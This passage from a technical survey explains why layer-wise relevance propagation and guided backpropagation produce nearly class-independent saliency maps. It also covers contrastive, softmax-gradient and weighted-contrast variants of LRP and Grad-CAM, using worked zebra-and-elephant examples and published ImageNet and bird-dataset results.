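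Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, tested whether the results of these passes depend on the output they start from. They ran AlexNet on a photograph of a house and kept everything from the forward pass fixed. They started the backward pass from the most active unit, from another unit chosen at random, and from a random positive mixture of all units. The resulting images hardly changed, especially when the pass started from a deep layer. This was true of deconvolution, the plain gradient and a hybrid they called DeSaliNet. According to *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), DeSaliNet is a reinvention of guided backpropagation.

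Gu and colleagues found the same with LRP in 2018. On AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet, the maps for the three highest-scoring classes were almost identical to each other and to a map for ten classes drawn at random from the top hundred. They used the z-plus rule everywhere except in the first layer, where a different rule allows for negative pixel values.

These judgements were made by eye, but Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, measured how similar the map for the correct class was to the map for a random class on 200 ImageNet pictures. Their structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images, was very close to 1 for the z-plus rule and the methods that behaved like it, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the remaining methods. For one picture, they scaled the z-plus maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" to run from 0 to 1 and found a difference of 0.000371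 between them.

The evidence on the plain gradient conflicts. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) picked two classes at random for each of 10,000 pictures and measured the distance between the two maps. In VGG16, the average distance was much larger for the gradient than for deconvolution or guided backpropagation. The Pointing Game results suggest the same, since the gradient did clearly better than deconvolution and LRP on the difficult pictures. The conflicting findings may both be right, because gradient maps are noisy. Two of them can differ a great deal from pixel to pixel and still cover the same object, and a person looking at them would notice the object.

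### ReLU masks and pooling switches

Gu and colleagues attribute this similarity to the information that every backward pass takes from the forward pass. Relevance can only pass through units that were active (the ReLU masks) and positions that had the largest response (the pooling switches), whatever the class. The same pixels therefore receive relevance each time, and only the amounts differ. They also ruled out the first-order Taylor expansion behind the LRP rules as a cause, by proving that including the higher-order terms leads to the same rules.

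Masks and switches hold a lot of information about the image. Mahendran and Vedaldi trained networks to reconstruct an image from a classifier's output, with and without masks and switches. The error with both was 15% lower than with switches alone and 46% lower than with masks alone.

But the masks and switches only determine which pixels can receive relevance, not how much each one gets. Sixt and colleagues reject them as the explanation for the similar maps, and one method they tested, LRP-z, is a good control. This version of LRP keeps negative contributions and divides by the sum of all contributions, positive and negative. In a network of linear layers, ReLUs and max pooling, it equals the gradient multiplied by the input, so it passes through the same masks and switches as the z-plus rule. Its maps nevertheless change with the class. Masks and switches probably explain why all these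 maps trace the objects in the picture, but something else must make the z-plus maps nearly the same for every class.

### Products of non-negative matrices

The z-plus rule multiplies the relevance at each layer by a matrix with no negative entries. A small case shows the effect of doing this repeatedly. Suppose that there are two classes, that every layer has two units, and that each layer multiplies by

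$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

One class starts with the signal (1, 0) and the other with (0, 1). The cosine of the angle between the two signals is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they point the same way.

| Multiplications | First class | Second class | Cosine | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.80 | (3, 3) | (1, −1) |
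| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 | (9, 9) | (1, −1) |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 | (27, 27) | (1, −1) |

The sum of the two signals triples at each layer, while their difference keeps its size. Each class's signal is half the sum plus or minus half the difference, so the shared part soon becomes much larger than the part that separates the classes. LRP keeps the total relevance constant, which amounts to dividing by 3 at every layer. The shared part then keeps its size and the difference shrinks to a third at each layer, but after rescaling the map looks the same as it would without the division.

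Subtracting one signal from the other still recovers (1, −1), so a contrast can restore class information that neither map visibly shows. But after 15 layers, the difference would be about one part in 14 million of the sum, close to the precision of the 32-bit numbers most networks use. Contrastive Excitation Backprop avoids this rounding problem by subtracting just below the output and sending only the difference down. The example also has only two units, which leaves one possible difference. In a wider network, the differences for various pairs of classes can also become similar to each other, because the pattern that fades most slowly comes to dominate them.

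Sixt and colleagues prove the general result. Let $A_1, A_2, A_3, \dots$ be non-negative matrices of bounded size that approach a limit, and suppose that the limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. Then their product approaches a matrix of rank one:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty} A_i = c\,\gamma^T.$$

Every column of such a matrix is a multiple of the same vector $c$. Multiplying the matrix by any top-down signal $v$ gives $c\,\gamma^T v$, which is $c$ scaled by the number $\gamma^T v$. The class can change only that number, and rescaling the map removes it.

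The proof follows the widest angle between any two columns of the product. Let $s_n$ be the cosine of that angle after $n$ matrices. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces each column with a sum of the old columns, all with weights of zero or more. The new columns therefore lie within the cone that the old ones span. If $v_i$ are the old columns scaled to length 1, and $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the weights that form the two new columns furthest apart, then

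$$s_{n+1} \;\ge\; \frac{\sum_{i,j} a_i b_j \langle v_i, v_j\rangle}{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)\left(\sum_j b_j\right)} \;\ge\; s_n.$$

The left-hand inequality holds because a sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths, and the right-hand one because no inner product $\langle v_i, v_j\rangle$ is smaller than $s_n$. So $s_n$ never falls, and as a cosine it cannot exceed 1. It must converge to 1 if the limit of the matrices has no zero column and no two columns at right angles, because if it levelled off below 1, the matrices would keep raising it by at least a fixed factor and push it past 1. The theorem excludes right angles because multiplying by the identity matrix, whose columns are at right angles, leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged.

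The zebra and elephant network has too few layers for the maps to become the same, but the signals for "zebra" and "elephant" still grow more similar as they pass backward through it. Their cosine similarity is 0 at the output, 0.835 at the channels and 0.934 in the finished maps.

A real network has finitely many layers, so the speed of convergence matters. When Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with the dimensions of VGG16's layers, the non-negative chains converged exponentially and reached the limit of numerical precision after seven multiplications. Convolutions slow this down. A 1 by 1 filter never mixes locations, so its matrix columns for different locations are orthogonal and the signals converge only within each location. Larger filters overlap and gradually mix the locations. The class can therefore still make one region of the map brighter than another, even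 when it no longer affects the detail inside either region. Sixt and colleagues saw this in VGG16 with a mixed method that used LRP-z in the dense layers and the z-plus rule in the convolutional ones.

They measured convergence directly with a metric they call cosine similarity convergence (CSC). They replaced the relevance at a late layer with random numbers, ran the backward pass, repeated this with different random numbers, and calculated the cosine similarity between the two results at every earlier layer. Using five random vectors for each of 200 images, they followed 1,000 such paths through VGG16 and ResNet-50. Nearly all the modified backward passes reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. Even in a six-layer network trained on small images, the median for the z-plus rule was above 0.999999.

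### Which methods escape

The plain gradient, LRP-z and DeepLIFT, which all use negative values in the calculation, did not converge. Negative entries remove the guarantee of convergence, but convergence can still happen. Repeatedly applying a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1) keeps the two class signals at right angles. With rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2), the signals come to point in almost opposite directions, so the two maps have nearly the same pattern with the signs reversed. Sixt and colleagues found that LRP with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ still converged, although it uses negative contributions. Raising $\alpha$ to 5 and $\beta$ to 4 weakened the convergence in VGG16, but the maps were noisy.

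The clearest evidence about the cause comes from an experiment on DeepLIFT. This method explains the difference between an image's logit and the logit for a reference image, such as a blank or blurred one, and it tracks positive and negative relevance separately. The two mix at linear layers, because negative relevance becomes positive when it passes through a negative weight. When Sixt and colleagues switched off this mixing and changed nothing else, the maps for different classes became nearly the same.

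CAM and Grad-CAM avoid the problem by stopping at a late layer, and masking methods avoid it because they don't use a modified backward pass. Avoiding convergence allows a map to change with the class, but doesn't guarantee that it peaks on the right object. In the zebra and elephant network, LRP-z gives "elephant" a map of (4, 3, 0), which peaks on the zebra.

### The alignment account

The rank-one theorem does not cover deconvolution or guided backpropagation. They apply a ReLU to the backward signal itself, so the values they discard depend on the class, and no fixed matrix describes a layer. Nie and colleagues had already proposed in 2018 that these two methods give nearly the same map for every class because they partly reconstruct the image. They proved that in a small convolutional network with random weights and many filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input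 image, whichever class it starts from.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, extend this idea to LRP. By alignment they mean the cosine between a map $R$ and the image $x$:

$$\alpha(R, x) = \frac{\langle R, x\rangle}{\lVert R\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert}.$$

A negative filtering rule is a backward pass that drops some terms of the gradient and thereby increases the inner product between the signal and the layer's responses. Guided backpropagation drops negative signals, and the z-plus rule drops negative weights.

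Three filters are enough to show why this makes the maps for different classes more alike. Take an image with two pixels, (1, 0), and three active filters, (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). All three point to the image's side, since otherwise the ReLU would have switched them off. Suppose that one class sends them the signals 1, 1 and −1, and another class sends 1, −1 and 1. Adding up the filters with these signals gives

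- gradient: (1, 1.41) and (1, −1.41), with a cosine of −0.33 between the classes
- guided backpropagation: (1.71, 0.71) and (1.71, −0.71), with a cosine of 0.71

The alignment of each map with the image rises from 0.58 to 0.92. When many filters are spread evenly in all directions, the average of the ones that remain points in the direction of the image, whatever the class. Zheng and colleagues prove this for one hidden layer with random weights that favour no direction, whereas Nie and colleagues had assumed normally distributed weights. A second theorem shows that if the weight vectors are at right angles and equally long, a signal that matches a layer's responses produces a better-aligned result in the layer below than a random signal does. Alignment near the output therefore helps alignment further down.

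Their experiments with VGG16 support the mechanism. Alignment rose each time they replaced the gradient's rule with a filtering rule in another layer, starting at the top. It was clearly higher with random weights than with trained ones, whose vectors are further from right angles and vary more in length. This limits what the account can explain, because two maps that each have a cosine of 0.5 with the image can have a cosine as low as −0.5 with each other. Partial alignment in a trained network therefore does not by itself make the maps for two classes the same.

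Zheng and colleagues also tested the earlier theories by drawing random weights from a normal distribution, from a ring that favours no direction, and from a uniform distribution for each weight separately. The ring worked about as well as the normal distribution, and the uniform weights did much worse. This suggests that an even spread of directions matters more than the normal distribution, although the theorem by Nie and colleagues does not cover other distributions.

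They argue against the rank-one account on the grounds that it predicts the same map after any change to the top layers. Replacing those layers' weights with random ones did leave the maps largely intact. But when they set most of the weights to zero, keeping only 0.25% of the inputs to a dense layer and the first row and column of each convolutional filter, the maps lost much of their content. This is a problem for a broad reading of the rank-one account, but less so for the theorem, because removing most of the weights makes zero columns and columns at right angles more likely, and the theorem excludes both. Convergence in convolutional layers is also partly local, so a signal that reaches only a few places can leave the rest of the map empty.

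The alignment account has the advantage of covering guided backpropagation, and it suggests another use for maps that ignore the class. Zheng and colleagues treat them as a record of which parts of the picture reach the upper layers. In a trained VGG16, the maps of a bird kept its edges but lost the leaves and branches behind it. Zheng and colleagues also used a photograph of a loupe that a network had misclassified as a tub. As they started the backward pass from the responses of deeper layers, colour and background faded from the maps, while a drain and a human figure became more prominent.

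## Subtracting the other classes in relevance propagation

In photographs of zebras and elephants, LRP gave both classes what looked like the same map, but the numbers underneath differed slightly. Gu and colleagues observed that the pixels specific to a class receive somewhat more relevance in that class's own map than in the maps of other classes. Their method, contrastive LRP, therefore computes a second map for everything that is not the target and subtracts it:

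$$R_{\text{CLRP}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\text{dual}}).$$

The second map has two versions. The even version divides the target's logit $S_t$ equally among the other classes and propagates it down from there, so in a network with $C$ classes each of the others starts with $S_t/(C-1)$. The negated version reverses the signs of the target's top-layer weights, like the dual unit in Excitation Backprop, and starts with all of $S_t$.

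For "elephant" in the zebra and elephant example, the logit is 7, so the even version gives the zebra and horse outputs 3.5 each:

- elephant map, starting from 7: (4.667, 2.333, 0)
- zebra map, starting from 3.5: (3.182, 0.318, 0)
- horse map, starting from 3.5: (3, 0.5, 0)
- first map minus the other two: (−1.515, 1.515, 0)

In the negated version, only the stripes have a positive weight, so the second map is (7, 0, 0) and the difference is (−2.33, 2.33, 0). This difference is seven times the contrastive Excitation Backprop map, because LRP starts from 7 instead of 1. Setting the negative value to zero leaves only the elephant. In a real network, contrastive LRP also continues down to the pixels.

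One clear advantage of the even version is that it still marks the elephant, with (−2.01, 2.01, 0), if every class's weight for stripes rises by 1. The same change empties the dual unit, so the negated version marks the zebra again.

### Equal totals

Subtracting two maps makes sense only if they are on the same scale. Because LRP conserves relevance from layer to layer, each map sums to its starting value. Both maps in contrastive LRP start from $S_t$, so their difference sums to zero.

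Without equal totals, subtraction can leave much of the zebra in the map. If the horse map started from its own logit, 4, it would be (3.43, 0.57, 0), and subtracting it from the elephant map would leave (1.24, 1.76, 0). Starting from 7, the horse map is (6, 1, 0) and the difference is (−1.33, 1.33, 0).

Gu and colleagues preferred this to rescaling the finished maps, because the scale would then depend on the largest value, which may come from a single noisy pixel. That objection does not apply to dividing by the total, which Zhang and colleagues had done. Later descriptions of contrastive LRP include such a step. Sixt and colleagues, and Gur, Ali and Wolf (2020) in *Visualization of Supervised and Self-Supervised Neural Networks via Attribution Guided Factorization*, start each rival class from its own logit and then rescale the two maps to the same total. In the example this gives (−1.59,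 1.59, 0), close to the original.

Rescaling may be necessary in networks with skip connections. On 200 photographs of pets, *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) found that the z-plus rule lost a median of 45% of the logit at places where a skip connection adds two negative values. The rule passes relevance only to positive contributions, so the relevance disappears at these places. If the target's map and the rivals' map lose different amounts, their totals no longer match.

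Classes with equal total relevance can also differ in relevance per pixel. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) points out that when two classes have similar scores but cover areas of different sizes, LRP spreads about the same total over each area. A total of 7 comes to 0.01 per pixel over 700 pixels and 0.1 over 70. Where a class that covers a small area overlaps a target that covers a large one, subtraction can therefore erase the target completely, even if the evidence there supports both classes.

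### Weighting rivals by their probability

In a network with 1,000 classes, the even version gives each rival about 0.1% of the subtraction, whether it is the other animal in the picture or a teapot. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, call this penalty arbitrary. Their method, softmax-gradient LRP, starts from the gradient of the target's probability $p_t$ with respect to each logit:

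$$R_t = p_t(1-p_t), \qquad R_n = -p_t\,p_n \quad (n \ne t).$$

Since the other classes' probabilities add up to $1-p_t$, these values also add up to zero. Dividing them all by $p_t(1-p_t)$ gives 1 for the target and $-p_n/(1-p_t)$ for each other class $n$. The method therefore subtracts an average of the other classes' maps, weighted by probability, from the target's map.

For "elephant", the zebra class accounts for 99.75% of the subtraction and the horse class for 0.25%. The table compares the maps before negative values are set to zero.

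| Method | Start at zebra | Start at elephant | Start at horse | Elephant map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LRP | 0 | 7 | 0 | (4.67, 2.33, 0) |
| Even subtraction | −3.5 | 7 | −3.5 | (−1.52, 1.52, 0) |
| Softmax weighting | −0.0450 | 0.0451 | −0.0001 | (−0.011, 0.011, 0) |

The values in the last row are small because $p_t$ is small, and rescaling removes that factor. Relative to the target's starting value, the elephant's cell gets 0.24 with softmax weighting and 0.22 with even subtraction, so the choice between the two methods makes little difference with three classes.

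Iwana and colleagues argue for softmax weighting with a small network in which one hidden unit contributes strongly to the target class. Penalizing two rival classes equally reduces that unit's relevance to zero, and the target's relevance ends up on the wrong input. The example shows that equal subtraction can fail, but softmax weighting only helps if the rivals differ in probability. If they are equally probable, both methods propagate the same signal, apart from its scale.

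Adding two classes to the zebra and elephant network produces such a failure. Suppose it also has outputs for "tapir" and "anteater", each with weights of −1 for stripes, 1 for trunk and −1 for body. Their logits are −8 and their probabilities about 0.00000001, but under the z-plus rule all their relevance goes through the trunk to the elephant's cell. With even subtraction, each of the four rivals now gets 1.75, and the elephant map becomes (1.58, −1.58, 0), which marks the zebra. Softmax weighting gives the new classes almost no weight and still returns (−0.011, 0.011, 0).

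Softmax weighting can highlight an unrelated object when the target class is not in the image. Suppose the target is "horse" and the image shows a zebra and an elephant. Subtracting the other classes equally highlights the zebra, whose body is the main evidence for a horse. Softmax weighting subtracts almost only the zebra map, so the little relevance that remains falls on the elephant, and rescaling makes it look strong.

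Methods other than LRP can also start from the softmax. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) reports good results from this with XGrad-CAM and another gradient method, though some methods need small changes, such as leaving out a ReLU.

### Masking the most relevant patch

Gu and colleagues tested their maps on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. For each image, they found the highest point of the map for the correct class, replaced the 9 by 9 pixels around it with the dataset's average values at those positions, and measured how much that class's activation fell.

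| Method | AlexNet | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random patch | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, even | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, negated | 0.203 | 0.391 |

Contrast helped on both networks, but on VGG16 it added only 0.01 to 0.02, and guided backpropagation did clearly better than either version. Guided backpropagation hardly distinguishes between classes, so a high score on this test is not evidence that a method does. On pictures with one main object, a map that highlights the most conspicuous part of the object will score well whichever class it was computed for. Zheng and colleagues note that such methods generally perform well in tests that remove the highest-scoring pixels. The test also judges a map by only its top pixel, as Gu and colleagues themselves mention, and by a patch that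 covers 0.16% of the picture.

Another of their experiments is much smaller but gives better evidence of specificity. They took a photograph that VGG16 classified as a toyshop and chose eight active units in the network's first dense layer. LRP produced nearly the same map for all eight. The negated version of contrastive LRP highlighted a lion for one unit, a gorilla for another and a panda for a third. The even version does not suit hidden units, because the other units in a layer do not together represent the opposite of one of them. Masking the top patch for one unit usually lowered that unit's activation more than masking the patches chosen for the others. Two units that responded to the tiger shared a patch. Because every patch is tested on every unit, a map that always marked the same conspicuous spot would fail this test.

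### A stricter pointing game

Zhang and colleagues' Pointing Game uses only the highest point of a saliency map. Gu and colleagues observed that always pointing to the centre of the image scores surprisingly well on ImageNet, so they made the test harder. They keep just enough of the map's brightest pixels to account for a chosen percentage of its "energy", the sum of all its values. The map scores a hit only if all of these pixels lie inside the object's box.

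Suppose a map has four non-zero pixels with values of 5, 3, 1 and 1, and only the last lies outside the box. At 80% of the energy, the pixels with 5 and 3 remain and the map scores a hit. At 100%, all four remain, and the one outside the box makes the map a miss. Both versions of contrastive LRP beat plain LRP at every threshold on AlexNet and VGG16, which suggests that the subtraction removes relevance from the background and other objects. Guided backpropagation did better on VGG16 when only the strongest pixels remained, which is consistent with the masking test.

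Iwana and colleagues describe a different rule under the same name. They count every remaining pixel as a hit or a miss, and set the threshold by the percentage of positive pixels that remain rather than by their sum. With all positive pixels kept, the map above would score 75%. Softmax-gradient LRP was the most accurate of the LRP methods. Guided Grad-CAM was more accurate when less than 67% of the positive pixels remained, but softmax-gradient LRP was more accurate above that, so it had less stray relevance among its weaker pixels.

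Random points scored close to zero, which does not fit the rule as described. If every point counted separately, their score should be about the share of the picture that the box covers. The experiment may have used something closer to the all-or-nothing rule. Either way, the numbers from the two papers are not comparable.

### Asking about the second most probable class

Iwana and colleagues repeated the masking test on VGG16 with patches from 1 by 1 to 9 by 9 pixels, measuring the probability of the correct class. Softmax-gradient LRP lowered this probability more than plain or contrastive LRP at every patch size, but Guided Grad-CAM lowered it slightly more from 5 by 5 upwards. They recognised that the test might only measure whether a method finds the most conspicuous object, so they ran it again with the second most probable class as the target.

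Softmax-gradient LRP now came first at every patch size, and Guided Grad-CAM fell behind even contrastive LRP. Masking either the patch that plain LRP chose or a random patch raised the target's probability, probably because these patches often fell on the object of the most probable class. In the example, likewise, plain LRP's elephant map peaks on the zebra, and covering the zebra makes "elephant" more probable. Covering the elephant, where the contrastive maps peak, lowers that probability to 0.002.

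This is a much better test of class discrimination than masking for the correct class, because a map that ignores the target is now likely to move the probability in the wrong direction. However, it favours softmax-gradient LRP, which starts from the gradient of the same probability that the test measures. Guided Grad-CAM starts from the logit, and evidence that raises a class's logit can lower its probability. The second most probable class is also often another name for the same object, such as a similar breed of dog, so the test does not always involve two objects. Iwana and colleagues conclude that Guided Grad-CAM is largely limited to the dominant class, but their result could partly reflect the difference between logits and probabilities.

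### When subtraction removes too much

Softmax-gradient LRP almost entirely removed the spider from a map for "spider web", and the people and buildings from one for "submarine". It did poorly when the target filled the whole picture, probably because most of the other classes' relevance then falls on the target and is subtracted from it. It also did poorly when the target was a minor part of the picture, as in a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce". Iwana and colleagues attribute this second failure to the other classes overwhelming the target, and they found the same problem with contrastive LRP.

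Similar classes are especially difficult for the even version. ImageNet has about 60 kinds of bird, so when the target is a water ouzel, the other birds together make up only about 6% of the subtraction, and most of what they share with the target stays in the map. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their maps for similar classes look alike. They also found that the maps always differed between classes but did not always mark anything meaningful.

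Gur and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method, measured how well the maps cover the object. On ImageNet pictures with outlined objects, plain LRP assigned 74.9% of pixels correctly to object or background, compared with 53.3% for contrastive LRP and 54.5% for softmax-gradient LRP. Part of this gap may come from the cut-off for counting a pixel as object, which was the map's mean for plain LRP and zero for the other two. On PASCAL VOC, contrastive and softmax-gradient LRP assigned more pixels correctly than plain LRP (72.8% and 73.1% against 66.6%) but had lower average precision, which depends on how a map ranks the pixels. The researchers also observed that both contrastive methods separated two objects in the same picture but mostly marked edges.

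Those edges show that subtraction leaves the backward pass unchanged. *EVO-LRP* (2025) calls contrasting the maps of different classes a workaround. Sixt and colleagues found that contrastive LRP's output resembles the tiny difference between two nearly identical z-plus maps, enlarged until visible. They expect the same limit for contrastive Excitation Backprop, whose maps would again look the same for every class if there were more dense layers below the subtraction.

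## Explaining one class against another with logit differences and the softmax

Relevance propagation gives a contrast little to work with, because the maps for two classes can be almost identical before the subtraction. Grad-CAM's maps usually differ more, and until the final ReLU they also contain negative values, which are evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues used these values for what they called counterfactual explanations. They reversed the sign of the gradient before averaging it,

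$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i -\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_i},$$

then added up the feature maps and applied the ReLU as usual. The resulting map marks regions that lower the class score. Removing what is there should make the network more confident in the class.

In the zebra and elephant example, the elephant's weights of (−1, 2, 1) become (1, −2, −1). Leaving out the constant factor of 1/3, the map is

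- zebra cell: 1 × 6 − 2 × 0 − 1 × 18 = −12
- elephant cell: 1 × 0 − 2 × 3 − 1 × 3 = −9
- grass cell: 0

The ReLU turns all of these values into zeros, so the map is blank even though the stripes count against "elephant". The stripes contribute −6 in the zebra's cell, but the zebra's body contributes 18 there, and Grad-CAM sums the channels before applying the ReLU. Applying the ReLU to each channel before summing would give (6, 0, 0).

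The blank map correctly describes the elephant logit but is misleading about the classifier's confidence. As in the occlusion example, covering the zebra lowers the elephant logit but makes "elephant" much more probable. Most of the zebra's effect on that probability comes through the zebra logit, which the gradient of the elephant logit does not measure.

### Starting the backward pass from the probability

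Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), showed how to bring the other logits in without computing a separate map for each class. They start the backward pass from the target's probability $P_t$ instead of its logit. The logits then receive the same starting values as in softmax-gradient LRP, and by the chain rule the gradient with respect to the feature maps is

$$\nabla P_t = P_t(1-P_t)\Big(\nabla S_t - \sum_{s \ne t} \alpha_s \nabla S_s\Big), \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{P_s}{1-P_t}.$$

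The weights $\alpha_s$ add up to 1 and are the probabilities the rival classes would have if the target were left out of the softmax. If a map is linear in the gradient, the same equation holds for maps, so the map for $P_t$ is $P_t(1-P_t)$ times the difference between the target's map and the weighted average of the rivals' maps. Rescaling the map removes the factor $P_t(1-P_t)$.

Grad-CAM is linear in the gradient only without its final ReLU. Suppose a cell has a value of −3 in the target's map and −5 in the rival's. Subtracting the rival's value from the target's gives 2, which is evidence for the target, but if the ReLU is applied before the subtraction, both values become 0 and so does their difference. Wang and Wang therefore omit the ReLU and treat negative areas as evidence for the rivals. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ discard negative gradients at an earlier step, so a backward pass from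 the probability does not give the weighted subtraction for these methods.

With the CAMs of the three classes, which are Grad-CAM's maps without the ReLU and the factor of 1/3, the calculation for "elephant" is

$$(12, 9, 0) - 0.9975 \times (30, 0, 0) - 0.0025 \times (12, 0, 0) = (-17.96,\; 9,\; 0).$$

The peak is now on the elephant, and the zebra's cell is strongly negative. Multiplying by $P_t(1-P_t) = 0.045$ gives (−0.81, 0.41, 0), the map that a backward pass from the probability produces.

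Wang and Wang argue for a contrast because single-logit maps can change even when every class probability stays the same. If the weight for stripes rises by 1 for all three classes, the elephant's CAM goes from (12, 9, 0) to (18, 9, 0). The weighted contrast stays at (−17.96, 9, 0) because the weights given to the rival classes in the subtraction add up to 1, so the increase cancels.

### Mean, max and weighted contrasts

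The same idea can be written as a difference between logits. *DiffGradCAM* takes the gradient of

$$\Delta^t = S_t - \beta,$$

where $\beta$ is the mean of the other logits, their maximum, or their log-sum-exp, $\ln \sum_{s \ne t} e^{S_s}$. The derivative of the log-sum-exp with respect to $S_s$ is exactly $\alpha_s$, so the third option is Wang and Wang's weighted contrast without the factor $P_t(1-P_t)$. In this case $\Delta^t$ also equals $\ln\big(P_t/(1-P_t)\big)$, the log-odds of the target. Starting from the log-odds has a practical advantage, because $P_t(1-P_t)$ gets close to zero when the network is nearly certain, and rounding errors can then distort the map.

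The table shows the maps for all three classes in the example before any ReLU.

| Target | No contrast | Mean | Max | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | (30, 0, 0) | (18, −4.5, 0) | (18, −9, 0) | (18, −8.6, 0) |
| Elephant | (12, 9, 0) | (−9, 9, 0) | (−18, 9, 0) | (−18.0, 9, 0) |
| Horse | (12, 0, 0) | (−9, −4.5, 0) | (−18, 0, 0) | (−17.1, −0.4, 0) |

All three contrasts separate the animals and leave no positive value for "horse", which is reasonable because the picture contains no horse. Differences between CAMs can be negative everywhere, but those in softmax-gradient LRP must add up to zero, so it put a little relevance for "horse" on the elephant.

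With more classes, the mean contrast loses most of its effect. On a network with 200 classes of birds, Wang and Wang found its maps almost the same as ordinary Grad-CAM's, because the positive and negative maps of the 199 rivals cancel. This probably happens because, with the usual loss, each step of gradient descent changes the last layer's weights for a channel by amounts that add up to zero over the classes. The sum of these weights therefore stays close to its small initial value, so the average over the rivals is about −1/199 of the target's weight. Subtracting that average only multiplies the target's map by about 200/199. The zebra and elephant network behaves differently because its three weights for the body channel add up to 3.

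The max contrast compares a class only with its strongest rival. The two most probable classes are each other's strongest rival, so their maps are the same with the signs reversed, like (18, −9, 0) and (−18, 9, 0) in the table. Neither map reflects the third class. In one photograph, a bird's head supported both the most probable class, groove-billed ani, and the third, shiny cowbird. The weighted contrast showed that the head favoured the cowbird, but the max contrast did not. The two contrasts are practically identical when one rival has nearly all the remaining probability, as the zebra does for "elephant".

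### Testing the weighted contrast on birds

Wang and Wang tested the maps by keeping some regions of a picture and blurring the rest. They then measured the relative probability of each of the two most probable classes, which for class 1 is $e^{S_1}/(e^{S_1}+e^{S_2})$. They used only pictures in which the second class had a probability above 0.1. On CUB-200, the bird dataset, the second class had an average relative probability of 0.290. Keeping only the regions with positive values in its ordinary Grad-CAM map raised this to 0.406, and using the weighted map instead raised it to 0.776. The difference between the two maps was smaller on pictures of food, where the relative probability rose from 0.286 to 0.669 with the ordinary map and to 0.888 with the weighted one.

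*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) repeats the bird experiment with new code and a VGG16 network with batch normalisation. The experimenters blurred the same number of pixels for both methods, so neither could gain from having larger positive or negative areas.

| Regions kept | Relative probability before | Ordinary Grad-CAM | Weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive for the top class | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
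| Negative for the top class | 0.712 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Positive for the second class | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Negative for the second class | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

In the last row, the most telling one, keeping only the regions that supposedly count against the second class should have made that class less probable, but with the ordinary map it became more probable. Blurring much of a bird probably brings the probabilities of two similar species closer together whatever the map shows, so some of the rise from 0.288 to 0.461 may also have little to do with the map. The weighted contrast moved the probability in the right direction in all four rows.

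In the reproduction, as in the masking test of softmax-gradient LRP, a map that starts from the probability has an advantage because the measure is itself a probability. The result shows that the weighted map finds regions that separate the two classes, but the test is not a neutral comparison of the two methods as explanations.

In their other main experiment, Wang and Wang changed each pixel slightly instead of hiding regions. They moved pixels up or down according to the sign of the map and measured the effect on nine convolutional networks with 50,000 ImageNet pictures. The weighted contrast raised the target's probability and the accuracy the most. The equation they printed for this step cannot be the one they used, because it swaps the minimum and maximum meant to keep each pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value. For a pixel of 0.5 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.001, the printed limits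 are 0 and 1, when they should be 0.499 and 0.501. The equation also has an indexing error, and the experiment used an $\epsilon$ of 0.003, not the stated 0.001.

Repeating the experiment with these corrections gave similar results. The max and weighted contrasts raised the probability and the accuracy, while the plain gradient and the mean contrast mainly raised the logit.

The heatmaps, however, did not match. Wang and Wang wrote that maps without a contrast have much larger positive areas than negative ones. In the replication, the ordinary Grad-CAM maps had much larger negative areas for every image selected. The difference may come from how each group drew the maps, but the original paper does not describe its procedure. The numerical results are therefore better supported than the appearance of the published heatmaps.

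A contrast also changes the map less when one class dominates. For pictures in which the second class had a probability below 0.1, the top class had an average probability of 0.985. Keeping only the positive regions for the top class gave it an average of 0.981 with the ordinary map and 0.979 with the weighted one, and the experimenters saw no difference between the maps. One reason is that the remaining probability is often spread over many classes, whose maps cancel as they do in the mean contrast. The weighted contrast is therefore most useful for pictures in which no class dominates, or for explaining a class other than the top one, such as the correct label of a misclassified picture.

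Wang and Wang conclude that maps from the logit are better for locating an object, while maps from the probability show more of the contrast between classes. In the zebra and elephant picture, however, the map from the elephant logit peaks on the zebra. Their conclusion fits pictures of a single bird, where the contrast removes from the map the body parts that several species share.

### Finer-CAM and similar classes

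Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, argue that class activation maps miss fine details because of what they explain, and that the way they compute the weights matters less. A blue grosbeak and a grandala are both blue birds, and their classifier weights are similar, so Grad-CAM marks the blue body for both. Finer-CAM replaces the target's logit with its difference from the logit of a similar class $d$:

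$$\alpha^{c,d}_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \frac{\partial (S_c - \gamma S_d)}{\partial A^k_i} = \alpha^c_k - \gamma\,\alpha^d_k.$$

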